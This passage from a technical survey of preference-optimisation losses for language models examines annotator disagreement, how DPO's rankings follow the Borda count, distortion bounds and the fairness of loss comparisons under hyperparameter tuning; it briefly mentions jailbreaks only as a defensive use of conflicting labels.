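On the remaining tasks, Kim and colleagues set λ to −0.5. The reported gains there come from the clipped exponential loss, which in one case was blended with DPO's log loss. None of these gains came from powers above zero, which magnify labels most.

For the tests on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, was trained with β = 0.5 and R kept above 0.025. Against the preferred summaries, BPO won 61.0% of comparisons, f-PO 52.5%, DPO 47.0% and f-DPO 46.0%. Against the starting model, BPO won 71.0%, f-PO 70.5% and DPO 63.0%. On dialogue, the same λ had given a score half a point below DPO's.

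The benchmark tests used UltraFeedback data. For Llama 3 8B, they used SimPO's margin in place of DPO's. The comparison figures come from the SimPO paper. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
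| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 46.8% | 42.4% | 36.6% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| BPO on SimPO's margin | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

Kim and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, BPO's 55.9% was the best length-controlled score for a model of this kind in 2025. BPO beat SimPO by 2.2 points, and the standard error they give for the raw score is 1.5. On Arena-Hard, BPO's 95% interval runs from 35.5% to 39.7% and includes SimPO's result. BPO's answers were also about 6% longer, which may account for some of the larger gain in the raw score.

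Replacing the log loss with BPO's loss on DPO's margin raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled score from 15.1% to 19.1%. On SimPO's margin, that score rose by about 2 points, while the Arena-Hard score rose only from 16.6% to 16.9%. The gain on DPO's margin is easier to interpret because that run did not mix in the log loss, but it still combines the effects of a heavier weight on contradicted labels and a clip that stops the loss from increasing the margin beyond 5.8.

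## Are disagreements between annotators errors?

A loss that gives little weight to surprising labels treats them as probably wrong. But an annotator can contradict a good model for at least four reasons. They may make a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or overlooking an error in an answer. They may find the two answers equally good and have to pick one anyway. They may have a stable preference that most people don't share. Or they may read the instructions differently, for example by judging harmlessness when others judge helpfulness.

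Asking people to label the pair again can partly separate these causes.

| Cause of the surprising label | Same person, asked again | Other people | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually corrects it | mostly pick the other answer | discount the label |
| Near-tie forced into a choice | picks at random | split evenly | allow ties |
| Different preference | repeats it | mostly pick the other answer | personalise, or decide whose preference counts |
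| Different reading of the instructions | repeats it | mostly pick the other answer | clarify the instructions |

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, recommend similar responses for safety labels. They note that it is often hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from ambiguous instructions or differing values, because clarifying a rule can mean choosing whose values it follows.

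### How often annotators agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the 10,000 pairs diverged in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and 24% of the 12,000 pairs diverged in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, so measuring agreement on it would give too high a figure.

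Annotators agree even less on other tasks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five judges gave the same label to only about 25% of items, though they could choose from more than two labels. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared writing from different models, and two of them agreed barely more often than chance.

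### Why they disagree

Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded likely reasons for the disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common, recorded for 38% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting was recorded for 20% and 32%, and requests with more than one reasonable interpretation for 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, were recorded for 14% and 24%.

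Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotation errors. Their evidence shows that annotators usually could have had a sensible reason to disagree, but not that they disagreed for that reason. A wrong click can't be detected from the text, and their list of causes doesn't include wrong clicks.

The psychological depth study has better evidence that annotators weren't answering at random. Six of its seven annotators had an overall preference that closely followed their own rating of one quality, though the quality varied by annotator. One annotator mostly favoured the reasoning models and another mostly favoured the alternatives. The annotators seem to have weighed the same qualities differently, but the study didn't ask them to judge the same pairs twice, so it couldn't directly check whether each was consistent.

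Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels to find differences in how people read instructions. The model predicts whether the annotator will choose "unsafe" from the presence of concepts such as weapons or drugs, so a developer can compare which concepts different annotators react to. In a dataset of human safety ratings, they found both misread instructions and systematic differences between demographic groups.

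### Two groups, one model

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer B to A by 4 units. Everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model. The majority then picks A 73% of the time and the minority 2% of the time, so A wins

0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 2% = 52%

of choices. Average utility nevertheless favours B, by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. DPO's best margin is 0.07 in favour of A.

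The logistic function causes this reversal because it flattens out. If the minority preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, A would still win 51% of choices. *The Sign Estimator* also criticizes standard preference fitting for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Comparing utilities in this way assumes that a unit means the same for everyone, which choices alone can't confirm.

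We now add an answer C, which the majority likes 3 units less than B and the minority likes 2 units less than B. The last column of the table gives DPO's best fit if annotators compare each pair equally often.

| Pair | Majority | Minority | Pooled | DPO's best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 2% | 52% | 43% |
| B over C | 95% | 88% | 93% | 85% |
| A over C | 98% | 12% | 72% | 81% |

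No single Bradley-Terry annotator could produce the pooled column. The log-odds are 0.07 for A over B and 2.60 for B over C, so they would have to be 2.67 for A over C, which is a 94% preference rather than the 72% in the column. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that a mixture of Bradley-Terry annotators need not be a Bradley-Terry annotator. This can happen without errors or circular preferences.

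### DPO follows the Borda count

In the table, DPO ranks B above A even though A wins more of their direct comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why by proving that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average rate at which it beats the others. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO.

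The proof uses the fact that, at DPO's optimum, a small change in one answer's log-ratio leaves the expected loss unchanged. This requires the answer's average predicted win rate to equal its average actual win rate. If all answers are compared against the same mix of opponents, the predicted rate is the same increasing function of the log-ratio for each answer. An answer with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher log-ratio.

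The Borda counts in the example are 71% for B, 62% for A and 17% for C. B comes first because it beats C more often than A does. If C made up less than about 8% of the sampled answers, DPO would rank A first, even though nobody's opinion of A or B had changed. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change the ranking.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to check how often the ranking of options could depend on which options are compared. They estimated how much each political group liked each option and computed Borda counts. Changing how often each option appears as an opponent could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

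IPO has the same problem, because its objective is the average win rate. The Savage loss weights comparisons unequally, so it does not follow the Borda count exactly, but its ranking also depends on which answers the dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda rule.

### How much pooling can lose

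*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how bad the result can be for users on average. It assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that annotators pick the answer they value more with probability σ(k × difference in utility), where a larger k means more consistent choices. The paper writes β for k, but this is not DPO's β. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility.

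With one anonymous comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.07 at k = 4 and close to k/2 when k is large. The proof constructs a population that hides the best answer. A small minority gives one special answer a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The majority gives the special answer 0 and everything else a tiny positive utility. With the right group sizes, every comparison is an even split, so no algorithm can find the special answer. At k = 4, it is still worth 2.07 times as much on average as any other.

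DPO's distortion is at most the square of this bound, or 4.3 at k = 4, if there is no limit on how far the model may move from its reference. Adding such a limit can make the distortion grow exponentially in k. In the bad case, the dataset mostly compares two answers with a third that the reference model almost never gives. The rewards for the first two answers then depend on how they do against the third, even though the trained model can realistically choose only between the first two.

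A method called Nash learning from human feedback matches the lower bound even with the limit. It searches for a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. These bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the two-answer example, choosing A instead of B gives a ratio of 1.7 if each person's less preferred answer is worth 0.

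### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

A's 52% share could come from the two groups above or from identical annotators who all prefer A by 0.07 in utility. The labels would have the same distribution in both cases, but average utility favours B in the first and A in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, whichever continuous link function relates annotators' utilities to their choices.

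*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) extends the problem to ties. An even split can mean that every annotator chooses at random, that two equal groups firmly disagree, or that everyone considers the answers equal and flips a coin. If the choices are forced and anonymous, the labels look the same in all three cases, so no choice of loss can distinguish them.

Some methods try to infer the groups anyway. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, criticise the usual reliance on binary comparisons and the assumption that annotators share the same preferences. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), these methods alternate between guessing which group each annotator belongs to and training a model for each group. They need either richer feedback or extra assumptions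 about the groups.

### Repeated labels and known annotators

Asking the same person twice provides some of the missing information. Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two people disagree about a pair with how often one person contradicts their own choice. The gap between these rates measures stable disagreement. In the 70/30 example, two people disagree about A and B 50% of the time, but one person asked twice changes their answer only 29% of the time. If all annotators preferred A by 0.07, both rates would be 50%.

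Asking the same person twice assumes that their two answers are independent apart from the influence of their stable views. Someone who remembers their first choice may repeat it, which would make the disagreement look more stable than it is. We also can't tell from a repeated answer whether the person has an unusual preference or misread the instructions.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, and then approximately correct DPO's predicted probabilities for that variation. An exact method exists if representatives of every group label every pair, but it is wasteful because it uses only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose a panel has seven people from the majority, who each prefer A with strength 1, and three from the minority, who each prefer B with strength 4. The odds that all ten pick A rather than all pick B are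 e^(7 × 1 − 3 × 4), or about 1 to 150. Dividing the logarithm of these odds by ten gives −0.5, the correct average preference for A. But only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three equally common types of annotator, any loss of this kind that recovers the average reward must ignore every pair on which the types disagree, which wastes data. They tested training on unanimous labels with Llama 3 8B and three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They sampled the types' choices repeatedly until all three agreed, and using these labels raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. As a more practical approach, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO.

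A model can give different people different answers if it has information about who is asking. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that adapts to known, possibly overlapping groups, using one comparison per person. On people's ratings of four coffees, their method's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Knowing the groups helps only if members of a group have similar tastes. If membership is unrelated to preferences, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound still applies.

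### Letting annotators call a tie

A forced choice between equally good answers does little harm if many people label the pair, because their choices average out. With only one label per pair, DPO keeps training the model to prefer an answer that won by chance. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in reward models trained on majority votes. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one such model still predicted, on average, a 66% chance that the higher-scoring answer would win.

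Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend both the Bradley-Terry model and DPO to include ties. A simple way to build such a model is to suppose that annotators call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than c. The probabilities are then

- A wins: σ(u − c)
- tie: σ(u + c) − σ(u − c)
- B wins: σ(−u − c)

where u is the margin in favour of A. At c = 1, annotators call a tie 46% of the time when u = 0 and 22% when u = 2. The loss for a tie, minus the logarithm of its probability, is lowest at u = 0. If the model favours A by 4, a tie label pulls the margin back with a weight of 0.95, almost as hard as a label for B would under DPO.

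If these annotators had to choose and flipped a coin for each tie, the link would be the average of σ(u − c) and σ(u + c). Kallus used a link of the same form to test DPO with a wrong link. Forcing annotators to break ties can therefore distort the link even when they all have the same preferences. Letting them abstain also allows researchers to measure directly how common ties are, which they can't do with repeated forced choices.

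### Do redescending losses suppress minorities?

The objection to these losses is that they give less weight to labels that a model trained mostly on majority labels rates as unlikely. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate who this might harm with a college admissions chatbot that learns from mostly well-off users, who rarely want to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A label in favour of such information looks like an outlier, although it matters far more to the person who gave it than the opposite label does to anyone else.

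How much a loss suppresses such views depends on its shape. When trained on A and B alone, DPO and the Savage loss both give A a 52% chance of beating B, because both are proper. The sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO at its default setting push the margin towards infinity, so the 30% who strongly prefer B would never get it. With C in the data, DPO gives B a 57% chance of beating A and the Savage loss gives it 54%, while the sigmoid loss is lowest when A always beats B.

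The case for these losses is that annotators do make slips, and slips on clear pairs can do a lot of damage. Discounting dissent can even bring the model closer to the population's average preferences. In the earlier example of close and clear pairs, suppose that 10% of annotators have exactly the opposite tastes. Their labels have the same distribution as random flips, so DPO again estimates a close-pair margin of 0.55, and the Savage loss, measured as the Brier score, estimates 0.60. The population's average margin is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. The Savage loss is closer to this average, and also closer to 1, which would be the right value if the 10% were slips.

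The result changes if the dissenters' preferences are five times as strong. The average then falls to 0.4, while DPO estimates 0.53 and the Savage loss 0.55, so both are too high and DPO is slightly closer. In these examples, pooling causes most of the harm, and replacing DPO with a proper redescending loss adds little to it. A symmetric loss is much riskier for the minority.

Deleting the flagged labels carries a similar risk. If 10% of a pair's labels differ from the majority and a filter removes them all, the remaining labels are unanimous and DPO has no finite best margin. The filter can't exempt sincere disagreements, because it is impossible to tell from a single label whether the annotator made a mistake.

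### A quarter of Anthropic's labels

Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data are wrong, but their formula can count sincere minority choices as errors. Annotators who split 75 to 25 on every pair could produce the same estimate without anyone making a mistake. Two annotators would then agree on 62.5% of pairs.

Labels in the dataset can also conflict because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, annotators judged one part of it by helpfulness and another by harmlessness. A model trained on both parts together has no information about which criterion applied, so a label that is correct under one can look like an error under the other. The flagged examples about cocaine and a hidden camera may be cases of this.

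Such conflicts can be useful. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, make helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It detected where the two criteria conflicted, and penalising answers with uncertain scores made the model much less likely to prefer jailbroken answers. Deleting the labels on one side of the conflict would remove the information this method relies on.

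A small relabelling study could show how much of the 25% is error. Researchers would take a few hundred flagged pairs, tell new annotators which criterion applied, allow ties, and ask each person about the same pair twice, some weeks apart. If the flagged labels were slips, the new annotators would mostly reject them both times. Frequent ties would suggest that the original annotators had to choose between responses they found about equally good. If the new annotators disagreed with each other but each gave the same answer both times, that would suggest differences in taste. If most of them supported the flagged labels once they knew the criterion, the original labels were correct and the model had lacked the context to predict them.

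## Do the differences between losses survive careful tuning?

Most experiments so far come from people testing their own loss, and many of these experiments used one β for every method or tuned the new method more than the old ones. In the few studies that try to compare losses fairly, the log and squared losses usually reach about the same quality when each has its own β, but their results differ after long training. None of these studies both tunes robust losses separately and tests them on labels with known human errors.

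### Similar peaks at different values of β

Tang and colleagues compared their six losses on a summarisation task. A preference model with 11 billion parameters served as the true judge, comparing each summary with one from a fixed baseline model. For each loss, they tried a range of β values and two learning rates. They trained for 20,000 steps and scored the model every 2,000 steps.

Win rate first rises and then falls as the model's KL divergence from the starting model grows. The six losses produced similar curves, with peaks at similar win rates and divergences. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with β near 1, while the other four mostly did best with β closer to 10.

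The small-margin approximation explains only part of that gap. It suggests that the squared and exponential losses need the same β, and that the log loss needs twice as much. Either the tails matter too, or the peaks are too broad to locate precisely.

In a second test, the language model PaLM-2 judged 2,000 summaries. All the losses did best at β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. Changing the test moved the best β about as far as changing the loss did. Tang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right β seems to matter more than choosing the loss.

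### Eight methods with separate tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods using the same starting models and data. Each method was tested with at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates. Four of the methods are pairwise, so their loss depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, so they raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score regardless of the gap.

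The table shows each method at its best settings. The summaries come from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the Arena-Hard answers come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Type | Win rate, summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
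| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

DPO and IPO use the same margin and differ only in f, so comparing them best isolates the effect of f. They tie on both tests. The summary scores have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so only ASFT differs clearly from the rest. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. With four methods of each type, this would happen by chance 1 time in 70 (p = 0.014) if the type made no difference. A 7B Mistral model showed the same pattern, but results for the 3B Llama on UltraFeedback were mixed.

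Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste model capacity. In DPO's derivation, a constant for each prompt cancels when two answers are compared. It doesn't cancel in a pointwise loss, so training also uses capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together. They expect this to matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has more capacity than it needs on easy tasks and no method does well on hard ones.

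Another, simpler reason to distrust pointwise losses on this kind of data is that they treat the rejected answer as bad, even when the annotator was choosing between two good ones.

Some differences between pairwise methods remained. With Mistral, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, a gap well outside the error bars, although IPO had the best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2. But SimPO changes the margin as well as the loss, and it has an extra parameter tuned for Mistral.

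On UltraFeedback, DPO did best with β at 0.01, 0.003 and 0.005 for the three models. IPO's best setting, converted to GPO's units, was 0.002 for all three. The small-margin approximation predicts that IPO's setting should be half of DPO's, which is correct to within a factor of 2.5. All of these values are far below 0.1, which many comparisons use for every method.

### Curvature, the reference model and the data

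Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, argue that the loss should matter. They assume a proper loss and a target model that minimises it on every pair. They then bound how far a trained model can be from that target. The bound grows with

C × ε / c,

where ε is how far training stopped above the lowest possible loss, c is the curvature of the loss and C measures how poorly the data cover the answers the target would give.

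The squared loss has the same curvature at every margin, but the log loss has curvature p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and shrinks almost exponentially as the margin grows. When margins are large, a model can therefore have a log loss close to the minimum and still be far from the target.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, once with the log loss and once with the squared loss. By the end, the log-ratios of the two answers differed by about 73 on average under the log loss. At β = 0.1 that is a margin of 7.3, where the loss has a curvature of 0.00066. Under the squared loss, the log-ratios differed by 4.7 and the curvature was 2. The summaries improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. Their quality peaked after about 2,000 steps under the log loss and then collapsed, while under the squared loss it stayed near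 its peak up to step 20,000.

This is good evidence about long training, but weaker evidence that the squared loss is better. Agarwal and colleagues used one learning rate for both losses and three values of β, and the log loss did best at the smallest β. Stopping at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse. The theorem doesn't settle which loss is better either, because an ε measured in log loss and an ε measured in squared error are different quantities. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the annotator assumed by the squared loss is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry one.

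The experiments also varied the normalising policy, the model whose log-probabilities the loss subtracts. When this is the reference model, the ideal result is the reference model reweighted by reward. When it is a uniform policy, the loss uses raw log-probabilities, and the ideal result no longer depends on the reference model. Under the squared loss, normalising by the reference model gave consistently better summaries. Under the log loss, the uniform version was slightly better early on and worse later, but by then both versions had collapsed.

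The choice of pairs affects the result through C. If the pairs lack the kind of answers the target would give, no loss can correct the scores for those answers. When one model can fit every pair, the choice of pairs affects only how accurately training finds the optimum. When no model can, it also changes the optimum itself. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that in this second case DPO still has a unique optimum but generally no closed formula for it, while IPO does have a closed formula.

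### Replications that include robust losses

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each. The versions included IPO, the hinge loss, conservative DPO and a distributionally robust DPO. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, DPO scored 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. No version was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple tests, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

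The failure to find a winner is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. With five runs each and such a strict threshold, a method as variable as DPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to count as better, and ORPO led by 4.1. Li also found that a software bug had removed the variation between seeds in part of the work, and reran some methods with three seeds. In those runs, IPO scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a gap five times DPO's standard deviation. Rankings also changed with model size, and SimPO was the best method at seven billion parameters.

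Every version used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate. The model produced the pairs itself from mathematics problems, so there were no human labeling errors for a robust loss to mitigate.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compared robust methods on UltraFeedback without adding any flips. They too invented one of the methods they tested. The table shows each method's win rate against DPO, averaged over seven sets of prompts, so 50% means a tie.

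| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Phi-2, 2.7B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Dr. DPO | 51% | 51% | 47% |
| ROPO | 51% | 60% | 59% |
| PLC-DPO | 54% | 59% | 63% |

Conservative DPO did worse than DPO with every model, as it did in Luo and colleagues' tests with flipped labels. ROPO's lead on the two larger models is harder to interpret, because Liang and colleagues found that ROPO's loss function alone slightly lowered the score on data with no added flips.

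### What a fair test has to match

Careful tuning must first account for β. Near the reference model, a loss behaves like DPO with β multiplied by the ratio of the slope of its implied link at zero to DPO's slope there. The table gives the resulting DPO-equivalent β for losses that all run at β = 0.1.

| Loss at β = 0.1 | DPO's β with the same start |
|---|---|
| IPO, exponential | 0.2 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.17 |
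| Savage | 0.1 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.06 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.013 |
| Sigmoid, Hölder-DPO at its default | 0 |

A zero means that, to second order, the loss does not pull the margin back. DPO's best values of β on UltraFeedback were 0.003 to 0.01, so at a shared β of 0.1, ROPO starts closer to DPO's best setting than DPO does. ROPO could therefore beat DPO even if every label were correct. The same effect could explain why the sigmoid loss beat DPO in Nishimori and colleagues' test before they flipped any labels, and why conservative DPO tends to lose. A sweep of β for DPO would show how much of these gaps this effect explains.

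The learning rate matters just as much. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, kept DPO's loss fixed and varied only β and the learning rate. For a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, the best setting would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons, but would beat the model from before DPO in only 73.3%. The worst settings were worse than no DPO. Few of the differences between losses in earlier sections are as large as the gap between the best and worst settings.

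Good settings also don't carry over reliably between datasets or model sizes. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings on one preference dataset were the worst of nine on UltraFeedback for their two largest models. Rankings of settings also reversed between small and large models. Comparing losses using the values recommended in each method's own paper is therefore not enough.

Gradient scale is the third requirement. Optimisers such as Adam cancel most of the effect of multiplying a loss by a constant, but gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update's gradient, affects losses with larger gradients more. With the best settings for the eight-billion-parameter Llama in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio difference starts at 1,000 for IPO and 0.0015 for DPO. Their cap was 2, so it probably cut IPO's gradient at nearly every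 step and DPO's far less often.

A fair comparison also requires trying the same number of settings for each method. If eight settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the best of the eight will score about 2 points too high on average. A loss with an extra parameter has more settings to try, and so more chances to score too high by luck. Repeating runs with new seeds doesn't replace searching over settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that scores on control tasks varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases.

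Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing settings. Its scale differs between losses, and Mahadik and colleagues found that even within DPO, the setting with the lowest validation loss had a chat score that was, on average, more than halfway down the range from best to worst. Short trial runs were a better guide, because the ranking of settings after about 30% of training already resembled the final one.

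### What judge scores leave out

If a study met all these requirements and used another language model to score the models on a standard benchmark, its results would show which loss produces the answers that the judge rates highest. We would still learn little about annotator error, because nobody knows which training labels were wrong.

The judge may also share the labels' faults. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model. If that model and the judge both favour long answers, a loss that learns this bias will score higher than one that resists it. Mahadik and colleagues found that two judges ranked DPO settings almost identically for every model except the smallest, but they point out that this can't rule out biases the judges share.

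A judge can have the opposite problem and apply a different standard from the annotators. Agarwal and colleagues told their judge that it "prefers very short and high quality summaries", but the people who labelled the training data weren't working from that prompt. As with Hölder-DPO, you also can't tell from a win rate whether a loss recovered the right preference probabilities.

### Where a difference should appear

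If every pair had its own free margin and many labels, all the proper losses that imply the logistic link would give the same model. The squared loss would come close after tuning. With slopes matched at zero, a 73% preference gives a margin of 1 under the log loss and 0.92 under the squared loss, and an 88% preference gives margins of 2 and 1.52. Short training also reduces the differences, because all smooth losses behave similarly while margins are small.

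The evidence fits this fairly well. DPO and IPO tied when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both and trained for one pass over the data. Tang and colleagues trained for longer, but they could pick the best checkpoint. The large gap in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment appeared only late in training, after training with the log loss on single labels had produced large margins. The main exception is IPO's lead in Li's reruns, but these used the same β for both methods, so the lead may only reflect tuning.

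Wrong labels should matter when pairs share parameters, but tuning can offset some of the damage. When random label flips shrink DPO's margins, a lower β can make up for the overall shrinkage, but not for the extra shrinkage of large margins. Errors that all favour one feature, such as length, change what the model learns to prefer, and tuning β cannot undo that.

The tests with added flips are one way to separate robustness from tuning, because an advantage that comes only from a better effective β should already exist without added flips. In Liang and colleagues' test, ROPO's loss, used alone, gained 5 points on DPO as the rate of added flips rose from zero to 40%. That gain is better evidence of robustness than the gap at 40%, though the best β may depend on the flip rate.

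A sharper test would reverse labels only where the better answer is clearly better and also much shorter, then tune DPO and the Savage loss separately. If quality can be learned from the other pairs, the Savage loss should give the reversed labels less weight, while DPO should train the model to favor longer answers. If the same number of errors were instead added to pairs of similar quality, the Savage loss should have no advantage and might do worse.
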